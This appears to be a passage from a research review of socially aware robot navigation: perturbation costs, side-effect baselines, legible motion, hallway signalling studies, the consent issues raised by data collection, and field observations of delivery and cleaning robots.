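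People also change course because they like the robot. A visitor who walks over for a closer look has a large perturbation but may be enjoying the encounter. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this, though they saw it less often in their data than avoidance. Visitors who choose to stop can still disturb the people stuck behind them. Kidokoro, Kanda and colleagues note in *Will I bother here?* that a robot can attract crowds and cause congestion in narrow spaces. They designed a robot to anticipate this by combining models of pedestrian flow, interaction and walking comfort.

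A person's path is therefore better evidence of inconvenience than of fear. If a robot makes someone walk an extra two metres, it has inconvenienced them whether or not they mind.

### Choosing what to compare the robot with

The perturbation cost penalises any difference between the path people are predicted to take and the one they would be predicted to take if the robot stopped, even when the difference is an improvement. Suppose a robot that stopped in the middle of a corridor would make people drift 0.3 m to get round it. If it keeps rolling slowly forward and they drift by the same amount, the two predicted paths match and the cost is zero. If it moves aside and lets them walk straight, the paths differ and the cost is 0.036.

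Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, avoided this problem by penalising a simulated car only when it left a human driver worse off than in some alternative situation. They tried three alternatives: the car is absent, the car does everything it can to help, or the car keeps its speed. When the human wanted to turn right into the car's path, the car slowed down under the first two alternatives, because going first would have inconvenienced the human by comparison. Under the third, going first caused no extra inconvenience, so the car did.

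Research on side effects in reinforcement learning has examined the same choice in more general terms. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave agents in simple grid worlds a penalty for changing their surroundings relative to a baseline:

- With the starting state as the baseline, an agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. One test contains a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt, which the agent can remove before a hungry person eats it. A corridor robot with this baseline might try to stop people from leaving.
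- With a world where the agent never acts as the baseline, it may undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then puts the vase back because it would have broken without the agent.
- With a world where the agent skips only its latest action, neither problem arises, but a simple comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase has become part of the baseline.

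*SACSoN*'s comparison with a robot that stops now resembles the last of these baselines. Suppose the robot enters a doorway while the nearest person is too far away to be affected within eight steps. The robot is not penalized for entering, and once it is inside, the person has to wait whether it stops or continues slowly. Krakovna and colleagues handle delayed effects by also predicting what follows each alternative if the agent then does nothing. *SACSoN* also looks ahead, but only for eight steps.

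It would be stricter to compare people's paths with those they would take if the robot were absent, and Hirose and colleagues say their principle could extend to this comparison. A robot's presence alone can change how people walk. *Measuring the Effects of Autonomous Mobile Robot on Pedestrian Behavior* compared pedestrians' paths with and without a moving robot. When it was present, people took more account of it and of others moving nearby, and less of fixed structures such as borders. Such a comparison doesn't require predicting how any individual would have walked, so a building manager could make one by recording a corridor on days with and without the robot. But almost any trip the robot makes through a narrow corridor will disturb someone, so the manager would still have to decide how much disturbance a delivery justifies.

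The most recent version of the idea is *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which simulated encounters between pedestrians and a robot on pavements and in bottlenecks. It measured how much longer each pedestrian took than in an identical run without the robot, and compared three ways of controlling the robot.

| | Reacts late | Pulls aside and waits | Shares the avoiding with people |
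|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay per pedestrian | 1.25 s | 1.06 s | 0.65 s |
| Average delay for the worst-affected tenth | 5.13 s | 4.42 s | 2.80 s |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 2.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Robot's travel time | 22.9 s | 28.4 s | 24.2 s |

The robot that pulled aside and waited delayed people more, on average, than the one that shared responsibility with them for avoiding collisions, and it hit people more often. This is evidence, at least in simulation, against assuming that a robot is harmless because it gives way. However, the robot that shared responsibility hit walls or other obstacles in 7.1 per cent of runs.

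The results also depended on who was walking. Tan and colleagues had a language model use 600 fictional character descriptions to answer questions about how each character would react to a robot. They converted the answers into settings such as walking speed and preferred clearance. When they gave 202 of these characters a deadline and changed nothing else, the ranking of two controllers by average delay reversed in 22.4 per cent of comparisons, while the ranking by the robot's own travel time reversed in only 8.6 per cent.

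Fictional characters cannot show how often this would happen with real people. But if the effect is real, a robot that disturbs people least in mid-afternoon may not do so when they are hurrying to a morning meeting. *SACSoN*'s network learned from people in university offices, so its predictions may also be less accurate in a hospital.

### Whose path counts, and what people value

When several people are present, *SACSoN* calculates its costs only for the nearest moving person. The robot could spare that person a 0.3 m drift by making someone behind them drift 0.6 m, and neither cost would include the larger drift. Two colleagues standing and talking would not count if someone else was walking past. Hirose and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs better objectives for groups.

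*A Lightweight Crowd Model for Robot Social Navigation* (2025) predicts the density and movement of the whole crowd. Its planner minimises "social invasiveness", which is higher where the crowd is dense or moving differently from the robot. This covers more people than *SACSoN* does, but crowd density does not distinguish someone with a walking stick from anyone else. Averages can also hide the people affected most. In *PopNavShift*, the worst-affected tenth of pedestrians had about four times the average delay.

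In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) train an agent on its own reward plus a share of what others can expect to achieve after it has finished, with a "caring coefficient" setting the size of that share. To protect the worst-affected person, one version considers only whoever would be worst off. Another penalises the agent for making others' prospects worse without rewarding it for improving them. They also quote a remark by Dario Amodei and colleagues that applies to the curious visitor: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

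This approach can distinguish a welcome detour from an unwelcome one, but only if the agent has some idea of what other people value. Alamdari and colleagues assume the agent knows a range of possible values and how likely each is. Sun and colleagues assume the car knows the human driver's costs. A robot usually has no such information about a bystander. *SACSoN* avoids the problem by using only positions, so it treats every departure from the predicted path as bad. Designers therefore have to choose between a measure they can calculate and one that reflects what people want.

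Yang and colleagues offer empowerment as a middle course, which requires no knowledge of a bystander's goals. They distinguish it from earlier side-effect measures, which check whether a desirable state remains reachable. Suppose a robot blocks an office door but always moves away after a minute. The office remains reachable, but for that minute the person waiting has no influence over when they get in. Their empowerment would fall even if they were in no hurry. Empowerment would not measure fear, because a robot can frighten someone without reducing their control over where they go.

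### Approaching people to collect data

A network can learn how people react to a nearby robot only from recordings of close encounters. To get more of these, Hirose and colleagues trained a separate policy to drive the robot towards its goal while getting closer to pedestrians. This policy collected half of the HuRoN dataset. In a controlled comparison with five participants, the robot averaged 2.43 m from people under this policy, compared with 2.67 m under one that was not trained to approach them.

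With the approach data, the network's prediction error fell from 0.0095 to 0.0083, and the policy trained on that data had one collision with a pedestrian instead of eight. Future bystanders may benefit because a robot deliberately approached earlier ones. The people it approached had to put up with this while using the buildings, and they had not volunteered for an experiment.

The researchers consulted the human-subjects committee at the University of California, Berkeley, which decided that the study did not meet the federal definition of research with human subjects. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains and uses information through intervention or interaction with the person, or obtains identifiable private information.

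The paper does not explain the committee's decision, but there is a plausible case for it. The research was arguably about how a robot should drive, and people in a shared corridor can expect others to see them, so their movements there may not be private.

The decision is less obvious given the definition of intervention, which includes "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes. Sending a robot towards people to record how they respond seems to fit that definition, and the researchers did analyse the responses. The outcome then depends on whether a record of how someone steps around a robot is information about that person. Either way, the decision covers only whether the federal rules applied, not whether the researchers should have asked people first.

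A robot that seeks people out also undermines the compromise of asking for consent only from people who interact with it. That compromise works when people choose whether to interact, but a robot that approaches someone who only wanted to pass can start an interaction they did not choose.

People also have little control over what happens to the recordings later. Hirose and colleagues made HuRoN public, and *ACME*'s comparison of datasets lists it at 4,500 minutes and *ACME* itself at 1,761. *Tiresias* (2026) includes HuRoN in a benchmark for world models, which predict how a scene will change as a robot acts. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq et al., 2026) uses HuRoN to test whether vision-language models can recognise danger early. Both uses may be worthwhile, but someone who walked past the robot three years earlier could hardly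 have foreseen them.

The more recent *SELFI* (Hirose, Shah and colleagues, 2025) starts with a policy trained on recordings, then improves it by reinforcement learning as the robot drives around people. This lets the robot adapt to a new place, but the people there have to put up with its mistakes while it learns.

*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) takes training data from existing videos, so no robot has to approach anyone. The people in the videos follow their recorded paths whatever the simulated robot does. Training with these unresponsive people worked better overall than training with either of two models meant to predict people's reactions. This weakens the case for having robots approach people if the aim is a robot that reaches its goal. But the method can't help measure how much a robot perturbs people's paths, because the recorded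 people never react to it. They also may not have agreed to the use of their videos for training robots.

Researchers can also recruit people and ask them how comfortable they felt. *Bi3* surveyed its participants immediately after each encounter, including those in which the robot made a mistake, so its data pairs their movements with their opinions. Researchers can use such data to check whether the people who kept to their paths were comfortable.

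## Making a robot's intentions readable in a hallway

When a person and a robot meet head-on in a hallway, each has to pick a side. If the person can tell early which side the robot will take, they can move over gradually instead of having to stop or jump aside. Research on making the robot's choice clear mostly builds on *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013), which distinguishes two properties of motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what observers expect when they already know the robot's goal. It is legible if observers who do not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. In this research, the robot's "intention" is just the goal its controller has selected.

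### How predictable and legible motion differ

The two properties correspond to two probabilities. Predictable motion maximises P(path | goal), which is how likely an observer who knows the goal would consider that path. Legible motion maximises P(goal | path so far), which is how likely the observer considers the robot's real goal after seeing part of the path. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal).

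The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The probabilities of all the possible goals must add up to one, so a path can fit the robot's goal perfectly and still reveal little about which goal it has, if the path fits another goal nearly as well.

In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, a later and fuller version of the work, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) assume that observers expect efficient movement. A path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. If the cost is the length of the path, and all goals seem equally likely at first, then

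P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(distance to the goal at the start − distance to the goal now).

Suppose a robot is reaching for the right-hand one of two bottles, which stand 40 cm ahead of its hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. Every 5 cm counts as one unit of cost. Halfway along the straight line to its goal, the hand is 20.6 cm from the right-hand bottle and 25 cm from the other, so an observer would be 71 per cent sure it was going for the right-hand one. If the hand were 10 cm further to the right at that point, it would still be 20.6 cm from its goal but 32 cm from the other bottle, and the observer would be 91 per cent sure.

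The swing makes the path 4.4 cm longer. An observer who already knew the goal would consider the straight path 2.4 times as likely as the curved one, so the straight path is more predictable, though the curved one is more legible. An efficient path is both predictable and legible when it would make no sense for any other goal.

### What observers expected and understood

Dragan and colleagues tested the distinction with videos in which a character reached for one of two objects that stood close together. The character was a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person whose head was out of frame. The researchers recruited 432 people online. Some drew the path they expected, then watched a video and rated how well it matched. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew which object the character was reaching for.

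The legible paths averaged 6.75 on a score that rewarded early correct guesses, and the predictable paths averaged 5.73. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The predictable paths matched people's expectations better by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Both differences were statistically significant, but the effects were small.

HERB was an exception, because people found its legible path at least as predictable as the straight one. The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, and got five different answers. One thought it would move one joint at a time, and another thought it would grasp the bottle from above. Two expected it to reach from the right. One of them thought its hand looked big enough to knock over the other object, and the second thought a robot would be more careful than a person.

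A robot that meets strangers cannot assume that they all expect it to take the shortest path. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) propose estimating people's expectations from the movements they demonstrate and their corrections of the robot, but bystanders rarely provide either.

Exaggerating a path makes the goal clearer only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa showed 297 people one of seven versions of the dot's path, from a straight line to a very wide curve. Legibility rose as the curve widened, but stopped rising at a moderate width. In a follow-up with 90 people who saw only the first half of a path, those who watched the widest curve were less confident than those who watched the moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal. The researchers therefore limited how inefficient a legible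 path could be. Without such a limit, a hallway robot might swerve so far that people thought it was turning into an office.

Engineers are still working out how much exaggeration a situation needs. Recent methods generate the motion with diffusion models, neural networks that turn random noise into a path step by step. According to *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), an earlier method of this kind required someone to set the strength of the exaggeration by hand and did not account for how ambiguous the scene was. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) also treats the strength as adjustable, because an early curve shows the robot's intention more clearly but is less efficient.

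### Five controllers in one hallway

The people who watched these videos were never in the robot's way. But a pedestrian has to move at the same time as the robot, and usually cares more about which side it will pass on than where it is going. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) compared these two kinds of intention in a hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long, built from room dividers in a University of Michigan laboratory.

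In the first of two studies, 45 people played factory inspectors. They walked back and forth between two easels, putting coloured stickers on each, while a slim wheeled robot drove towards them head-on. The researchers told them that the robot was recording the colours. Each person completed five trials of six walks and filled in a questionnaire after each trial. The robot used a different controller in each trial.

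All the controllers used model predictive control. Twenty times a second, the program tried out 250 possible sequences of movements for the next three seconds, scored them and used the scores to decide what to do. It assumed that the person would keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. The controllers differed in what they added to the score:

- The no-signal controller added nothing. It only avoided collisions and made progress.
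- The destination controller added a reward for motion that showed which end of the hallway the robot was heading for.
- The fixed-side controller rewarded motion that showed which side the robot would pass on. The program picked the side at random and kept to it throughout the encounter.
- The adaptive-side controller rewarded the same kind of motion, but chose whichever side the person seemed less likely to take and could change its choice as they approached.
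- Social Momentum, a method that Mavrogiannis and others developed earlier, worked with the movement of the robot and the person as a pair. When two walkers pass, the line between them turns anticlockwise, seen from above, if both keep right, and clockwise if both keep left. The controller rewarded movements that strengthened whichever rotation had already begun.

The destination controller and the two side controllers estimated what a pedestrian would believe about the robot. For two passing sides, the formula is

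P(left) = exp(−*C*₁ / *λ*) / [exp(−*C*₁ / *λ*) + exp(−*C*₂ / *λ*)],

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of passing on the left and right given the robot's path so far, and *λ* (lambda) represents the pedestrian's inattention. Suppose the costs are 1 for the left and 2 for the right. For an attentive walker with a *λ* of 0.5, the exponentials are 0.135 and 0.018, so the walker is 88 per cent sure that the robot will pass on the left. For a distracted walker with a *λ* of 5, they are 0.819 and 0.670, and the walker is only 55 per cent sure.

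To make the distracted walker 88 per cent sure, the robot would have to increase the difference in cost from 1 to 10, which might take a much wider swerve than a two-metre hallway allows. The formula suggests that legible motion should help distracted people less, unless the robot exaggerates its motion more for them.

### Smoother walking, but not less discomfort

The table shows the average results of the first study. A person's acceleration is higher when they change speed more abruptly. Goyal and colleagues report it as a comparison between controllers, so the table ranks the controllers on this measure.

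| Controller | Competence (1–9) | Discomfort (1–9) | Person's acceleration (1 = lowest) | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 3 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 2 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No signal | 5.05 | 2.53 | 4 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 5 | 0.08 s | 9% |

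Conflict-resolution time is based on the predicted gap, which is how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. It measures how long before their closest approach this gap reached 0.8 m and stayed there. The researchers took the 0.8 m threshold from the passing trials in Eindhoven. At the participants' average walking speed, 1.63 seconds corresponds to a separation of about 2.3 m along the hallway, and 0.28 seconds to about 0.4 m. With the no-signal controller, people and the robot were therefore often almost side by side before they had settled how to pass.

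To calculate the robot's and the person's shares of the avoidance, the researchers compared each change of speed or direction with what would have happened without it. Even with Social Momentum, people did more than three quarters of the avoiding.

The destination controller came last on every measure in the table. Its signal gave people no new information, since the robot was always going to the far end of the hallway. The straight path to that end was also the most legible one, so the extra reward mainly encouraged the robot to keep going straight. This probably explains why it did less of the avoiding than the no-signal controller, a statistically significant difference. One participant complained that the robot "ignored my location". The result is good evidence against signalling an obvious destination, but people may want to know where a robot is going when it could take any of several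 corridors at a junction.

All three controllers that signalled a side led to significantly smoother walking than the other two, with no significant differences in acceleration among the three. Social Momentum and the adaptive-side controller also scored significantly higher for competence than the rest, and people found them less mentally and physically demanding than the destination controller.

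The results for comfort are much weaker. The adaptive-side controller caused significantly less discomfort than the fixed-side and destination controllers, but no legible controller caused significantly less discomfort than the no-signal controller. The largest improvement over the no-signal controller was 0.23 points on a nine-point scale. There was little discomfort to remove, because even the worst controller averaged only 3.09.

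The robot's speed may be one reason for these low ratings. It never exceeded 0.33 m/s, the manufacturer's recommended limit. That is about a quarter of normal walking pace and slower than any robot in the corridor trials. A faster robot would leave people less time to interpret its movements. Clear signals might then matter more, or people might have too little time to use them.

Participants also did not report that the legible controllers were easier to understand. The questionnaire asked whether they could quickly and accurately tell where the robot wanted to go, and the answers did not differ significantly between controllers. The wording may be partly responsible, because someone could take "where" to mean the end of the hallway, which was obvious with every controller. After seeing this result, Goyal and colleagues added an exploratory analysis of how people had behaved, using conflict-resolution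 time and the share of avoidance.

Most participants were in their early twenties, all came from a university, and on average they were fairly familiar with robots. They also knew why the robot was there and met it six times in each trial. A hospital visitor who meets a robot once, with no explanation, may find the same swerve harder to interpret.

### Walkers with their minds on something else

Goyal and colleagues' second study tested whether legible motion still helps people who are paying attention to something else. Another 45 people did the same sticker task while listening to a recorded passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They encountered only Social Momentum, the adaptive-side controller and the no-signal controller. The researchers compared the results with those from the first study.

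The extra task distracted people. They rated mental demand at 8.58 out of 21, compared with 4.14 in the first study, and walked at 0.96 m/s instead of 1.11. But 91 per cent answered every question correctly, so the task may not have been very hard. Someone arguing on the phone or looking for a hospital ward may have less attention to spare.

People still walked more smoothly with the legible controllers, although only the difference between Social Momentum and no signal was significant. Conflict-resolution time averaged 2.35 seconds with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive-side controller and 0.81 seconds with no signal. The robot's share of the avoidance was 24, 23 and 20 per cent respectively. Yet people's ratings of the three controllers did not differ significantly.

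Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people may respond to movement at the edge of their vision without consciously working out what the robot intends. If so, they could steer around it smoothly and remember little about it when they filled in the questionnaire. A simpler explanation is that the robot moved aside early, which gave even people who never looked up more room and less reason to brake or swerve. The formula for belief would not predict this benefit, because it describes only what people infer from the robot's path.

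The researchers also found that ratings varied less when people were distracted. They suggest that distracted people gave vaguer, more uniform answers, such as that the robot was "fine", and say this made differences between controllers harder to detect. But less random variation should make a difference of a given size easier to detect, so the controllers' average ratings must have been closer together. Perhaps people can only rate a robot's courtesy if they have noticed it.

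Goyal and colleagues tested whether distraction changed the effect of the controllers on any measure and found no evidence that it did, so their results don't establish that distraction removes the benefit people feel. A significant difference in one group and a non-significant one in another can arise by chance, especially when the groups contain different people.

In an exploratory analysis, the advantage of Social Momentum also seemed to grow with walking speed. Among distracted people, it reduced average acceleration by 0.12 m/s² for slower walkers and 0.25 m/s² for faster ones, compared with no signal. The test of whether speed and distraction jointly changed the effect was not significant. If the pattern is real, people in a hurry would benefit most from a robot that commits to a side early.

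Goyal and colleagues, like many researchers, treat abrupt walking as a sign of discomfort, but their results give a reason for caution. A robot that learned only from people's movements would infer that distracted people preferred Social Momentum, even though their ratings showed no preference. Smooth walking, like an undisturbed path, is better evidence of convenience than of comfort.

### Do bystanders want clear signals or more room?

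Some evidence supports engineers' common assumption that readable motion makes people comfortable. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites studies in which legible motion improved comfort, perceived safety and trust. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), reports that predictable and legible motion improved ratings such as trust or comfort in a task that a person and a robot did together. But a teammate needs to know the robot's goal to do their own part of the work, whereas a bystander mainly needs to get past the robot.

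A robot in a hallway usually signals which side it will take by moving to that side, which also clears the person's way. Conflict-resolution time cannot separate the effect of the signal from the effect of the extra room. If the robot moves half a metre to one side while the person looks at their phone, the predicted gap widens and the conflict counts as resolved, even though the person has not understood the robot's intention.

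The fixed-side and adaptive-side controllers resolved conflicts at nearly the same time and took nearly the same share of the avoidance, so neither seems to have signalled much more clearly than the other. Yet people rated the adaptive one as significantly more competent and less uncomfortable. The main difference was that it tried to take the side the person was leaving free. One participant praised it for "giving me space", while another complained that the fixed-side robot "didn't adapt to my walking style". People therefore seem to have valued a robot that adapted to them, and the fixed-side robot's clear signal did not make up for its failure to do so.

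Clear signals may still have helped people walk smoothly. In 69 per cent of encounters, the person and the robot passed on the conventional side. The proportion was 81 per cent with the destination controller and 76 per cent with no signal, because people then chose the side themselves. It was only about half with the fixed-side controller, which picked a side at random. People still walked most smoothly with the fixed-side controller, so its advantage did not come from following the convention. The advantage may have come from the extra room it gave people, since it did more of the avoiding than the other controllers did.

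In *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, Ikeda, Higger and colleagues tried to separate readability from other things people might want. They showed 166 people online four videos of a four-legged robot coming round a corner and passing someone in a hallway. In one video, the robot kept to the right, walked at 0.5 m/s and pointed its arm where it was about to go. The other three each changed one of these features, so that the robot ignored the convention of keeping right, walked at 1.3 m/s or did not point. People ranked all four from best to worst.

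The video with all three features ranked highest, and leaving out the keep-right convention changed the rankings most. This suggests that a robot that signals clearly can still annoy people by taking the wrong side. But the size of each effect depends on how strongly the researchers varied the feature. Speed might have mattered most if the robot had walked at 3 m/s. The participants had also just watched a video of people keeping right in the same hallway, which may have made them notice the convention more. And they were judging someone else's encounter, as annotators do when they train robots by comparing recordings.

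A better test would keep the amount of room the same and vary only when people learn which side the robot will take. If earlier notice alone made people more comfortable, readability itself would be useful. The robot would need a way to signal its side before it moved.

### Gaze and turn signals

Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) came close to running this test in *Using Human-Inspired Signals to Disambiguate Navigational Intentions*. They began by having two of the researchers walk towards pedestrians in a university hallway in Texas while looking where they were going, the opposite way or at a phone. An observer recorded a conflict whenever a researcher and a pedestrian bumped into each other, brushed past each other or had to shift sideways at the last moment.

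| Where the researcher looked | Encounters | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Where she was going | 60 | 25% |
| At a phone | 75 | 28% |
| The opposite way | 85 | 48% |

A misleading gaze caused far more conflicts than no gaze. Hart and colleagues suggest that pedestrians may be more careful around someone who is looking at a phone. People may likewise be cautious around a robot that gives no signal, but trust a signal that turns out to be wrong.

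The researchers then built a hallway 1.85 m wide and sent a robot down it towards one person at a time. The robot always moved to its left, against the local convention of keeping right. It signalled the move when the person was 4 m away and started it at 2.75 m, which was meant to be too late for anyone to react to the movement itself. The signal was an animated head turning left on a screen for some participants and a strip of lights flashing like a car's indicator for the others.

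All 11 people who saw the lights came within a metre of the robot, which counted as a conflict, compared with 8 of the 16 who saw the head. The robot made the same late movement in both cases, so the difference must come from the signal and not from how much room the robot gave. This is the clearest evidence in this section that a signal can change where people walk, but the groups were small, and the researchers excluded 11 of the 38 people they recruited because of software failures or procedural mistakes.

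The signals had little time to work because, at normal walking speed, a person and this robot would close the distance from 4 m to 2.75 m in about 0.6 seconds, while the head took 1.5 seconds to turn. Many people would have had to react to the start of the turn or slow down. Both the head and the lights might have worked better if they had signaled earlier.

The two groups' questionnaire answers afterwards did not differ significantly, even though one group had twice the rate of conflicts. Each person met the robot only once and saw only one signal, so they had nothing to compare it with. With so few people, the questionnaire could also have missed a moderate difference. Still, as with the distracted walkers in Michigan, a clear change in how people moved did not clearly show up in what they said.

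Neggers, Ruijten and colleagues (2022) point out in *Effect of Robot Gazing Behavior on Human Comfort and Robot Predictability* that a robot cannot look where it is going and make eye contact with a nearby person at the same time. A pedestrian may want to know both that the robot has seen them and which way it will turn. Many robots also have no face, so Ikeda and colleagues used an arm instead. They cite an experiment in which pointing prevented more conflicts than gaze.

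People can learn what a robot's lights mean. Hart and colleagues describe earlier work at the same university in which a robot first made a turn with its indicator flashing while the person could see it. People understood the signal much better after this single demonstration. Changing what the light meant made no significant difference. Conflicts occurred in 90 per cent of encounters when it showed where the robot would go, and in 80 per cent when it showed where the person should go. A robot in an office could teach its signals to people who pass it every day, but a visitor may first meet it in a narrow hallway, where there is no chance for a demonstration.

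### Body language, sound and text

Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of signals in *Do Robots Need Body Language?* In an online study, they showed 210 people short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, as it crossed someone's path, turned, passed a pedestrian or started to move. Each person watched ten videos and chose what the robot would do next from six options, such as "turn left" or "let the pedestrian go ahead". They also rated their confidence in the answer and their trust in the robot from 1 to 7.

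With no signal, people identified the robot's intentions correctly about 14 per cent of the time, slightly below chance. Body language, such as leaning into a turn or crouching to give way, raised this to 44 per cent. Accuracy was 58 per cent with lights, 82 per cent with spoken phrases and 88 per cent with written ones. Combining signals that agreed did not make people more accurate than speech or text alone.

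The test favoured text and speech. A phrase such as "turning left" practically gave people the answer they had to choose, and the screen on the robot looked larger in the videos than it would in real life. A pedestrian might not hear the phrase in a noisy street or might not understand the language, and a person walking behind the robot might not see the screen. Cohen and colleagues also had not optimised the body movements for legibility, so better movements might have been easier to understand.

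Lights did better in the online study than in Hart and colleagues' hallway, where nobody who saw them avoided a conflict with the robot. Online participants saw a diagram of the signals before they started and had plenty of time to think about each video. In the hallway, people had to work out an unfamiliar signal in a moment while walking towards the robot.

People's confidence did not always match their accuracy. Those who saw body language were about three times as accurate as those who saw no signal, but slightly less confident, at 4.2 compared with 4.7. People who saw no signal were usually wrong about what the robot would do but fairly sure of their answers. In a hallway, this could be worse than being unsure, because a confident person has less reason to slow down. A designer who chose signals by asking people how sure they felt might reject body language that would have helped people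 predict the robot's movements.

When a robot gave contradictory signals, such as leaning left while its text announced a right turn, people's confidence was no lower than when it gave no signal. Trust fell only slightly, and none of the differences in trust were significant. A designer who relied on these ratings would therefore have little indication that a robot's movement and screen conflicted. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that robots show what they will do mainly through motion, and use lights or speech to clarify what remains ambiguous. They add that a robot can make its goal clear and still move unpredictably, for example by jerking or suddenly changing its plan. A pedestrian may therefore know which side the robot will take and still not want to walk past it.

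## Robots in streets, public buildings and warehouses

The volunteers in the hallway trials knew they would meet a robot, but a delivery robot on a street meets people who are cleaning windows, unloading food or walking home with a friend. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, followed Starship robots in two English towns to see how the robots got past such people. They found that the robots often get through because people make room for them, for example by stepping aside, waiting or moving objects out of the way. Most of this passes without comment.

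### How people make room on a street

Two of the researchers filmed for three days in Milton Keynes and Northampton between August 2022 and March 2023, producing about 12 hours of video. They either ordered a delivery and followed the robot from the shop to the customer, or followed any robot they came across. The third researcher spent a week observing robots in Tallinn, Estonia, to check whether the same things happened there. The team then grouped similar clips and examined them moment by moment. This approach comes from ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies how people create order in everyday situations.

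In one clip, a window cleaner sees a robot coming, stops work and makes room for it to pass. A pedestrian would probably have hurried through, but the robot seems to slow down. The cleaner says "come on, then", tells it to hurry up and gives it a little kick.

In another, a restaurant worker is placing traffic cones around an open basement door. As a robot approaches, the worker pulls a trolley back, pulls it in further and then tucks in its front end. The worker also waits until the robot has passed before putting down a cone. All this takes about ten seconds.

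Pedestrians adjusted too. Two people walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamp post at the kerb. Someone caught between a robot and another post turned sideways and lifted their bag. When a robot braked for no visible reason, a person walking behind it had to stop sharply, with one arm out for balance.

Most people paid the robots little attention. Some pressed the button at a crossing for a robot, and one pulled a robot's antenna. Pelikan and colleagues argue that earlier research and news reports focus on this kind of help and abuse, although it is a small part of what happens.

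The researchers chose clips to illustrate kinds of behaviour, so the study can't show how often people made room. They also didn't interview the people they filmed, and the window cleaner may have been joking for the camera. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) combines walking alongside delivery robots with short interviews of people on the street, which can help make up for the missing interviews.

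### Why a smooth passage is not consent

Pelikan and colleagues warn that people who accommodate a robot do not necessarily accept it, which matters for any robot that learns from its own records. In the restaurant scene, the robot stopped briefly, turned and passed the trolley without touching it. If engineers score each passage by collisions and delay, this one scores well even though the worker moved the trolley three times. With enough similar records, a robot could learn that the gap beside the restaurant is wide enough and return every lunchtime.

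Suppose a robot uses a street 100 times, and on 60 of those trips a worker spends ten seconds clearing its way. A detour would add five seconds to each trip, or 500 seconds in total, and save the workers 600 seconds. If the robot chose its route using a score that counted only its own time, it would stay on the original route, and all 100 trips would be logged as successful.

Engineers could instead record what moved before the robot got through. Counterfactual perturbation, the estimated change in a person's path, would probably detect the two pedestrians falling into single file, but it could easily miss the restaurant worker, who hardly walked. A better record would also include trolleys, bags and interrupted tasks, though it would still measure people's effort, not their opinion of it.

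The seconds before the kick matter because a robot that recorded only the contact might classify it as an attack. The full clip shows that the person had already stopped work and stepped aside for the robot, which then moved slowly.

### Cleaning robots in a passage and an airport

How often people change direction near a robot depends partly on the robot and its route. In August 2023, researchers filmed 498 people walking past two autonomous cleaning robots in an underground passage in Ulm, Germany. Ninety-one per cent looked at the robot and 55 per cent changed direction. Sixty-four per cent changed direction near the larger robot, compared with 48 per cent near the smaller one. People also changed direction more often when the robots cleaned in offset rectangles, with many tight turns, than when they moved in circles (61 against 48 per cent).

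The larger robot and the rectangular route both took up more of the passage, so people may have needed to go around the robot more often without feeling less comfortable. The counts are also uncertain, because two people who coded the same footage agreed only modestly on who had changed direction.

About 95 per cent of the people who changed direction began to do so more than 1.2 m from the robot, so a robot that checked for reactions only within that distance would have missed nearly all of them.

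*Walking with Robots* examines six hours of video of two cleaning robots at a large European airport. In one scene, a robot stops in front of two groups of travellers, who stop as well because they cannot tell whether it is letting them pass or is stuck. After a few seconds they walk around it, and it sets off again towards a mother and child, who have to hurry to get past. Researchers call this the "halting problem". A stop that an engineer might regard as considerate helps people only if they know how long it will last.

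In one scene, a robot heads for the gap between the first two people in a café queue. They move apart to let it through, but it stops, wiggles and eventually goes around the queue, which forces a third person to move. Outside a toilet, a robot drives between travellers and their luggage, then blocks the door. These robots can detect people and bags, but not that the people in the café are queuing or that the bags belong to the travellers.

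The researchers picked out 40 noteworthy clips, some of which showed smooth encounters, so the clips can't be used to estimate how often the robots failed. They acknowledge that the delays were short and that the robots mostly avoided collisions and saved the cleaning staff time. But they also describe small frustrations that added up. If a robot delayed 600 travellers by three seconds each, they would lose half an hour in total, though probably nobody would lose enough to complain. Staff also had to drive robots away from crowds by hand, so some of the robots' apparent autonomy depended on staff.

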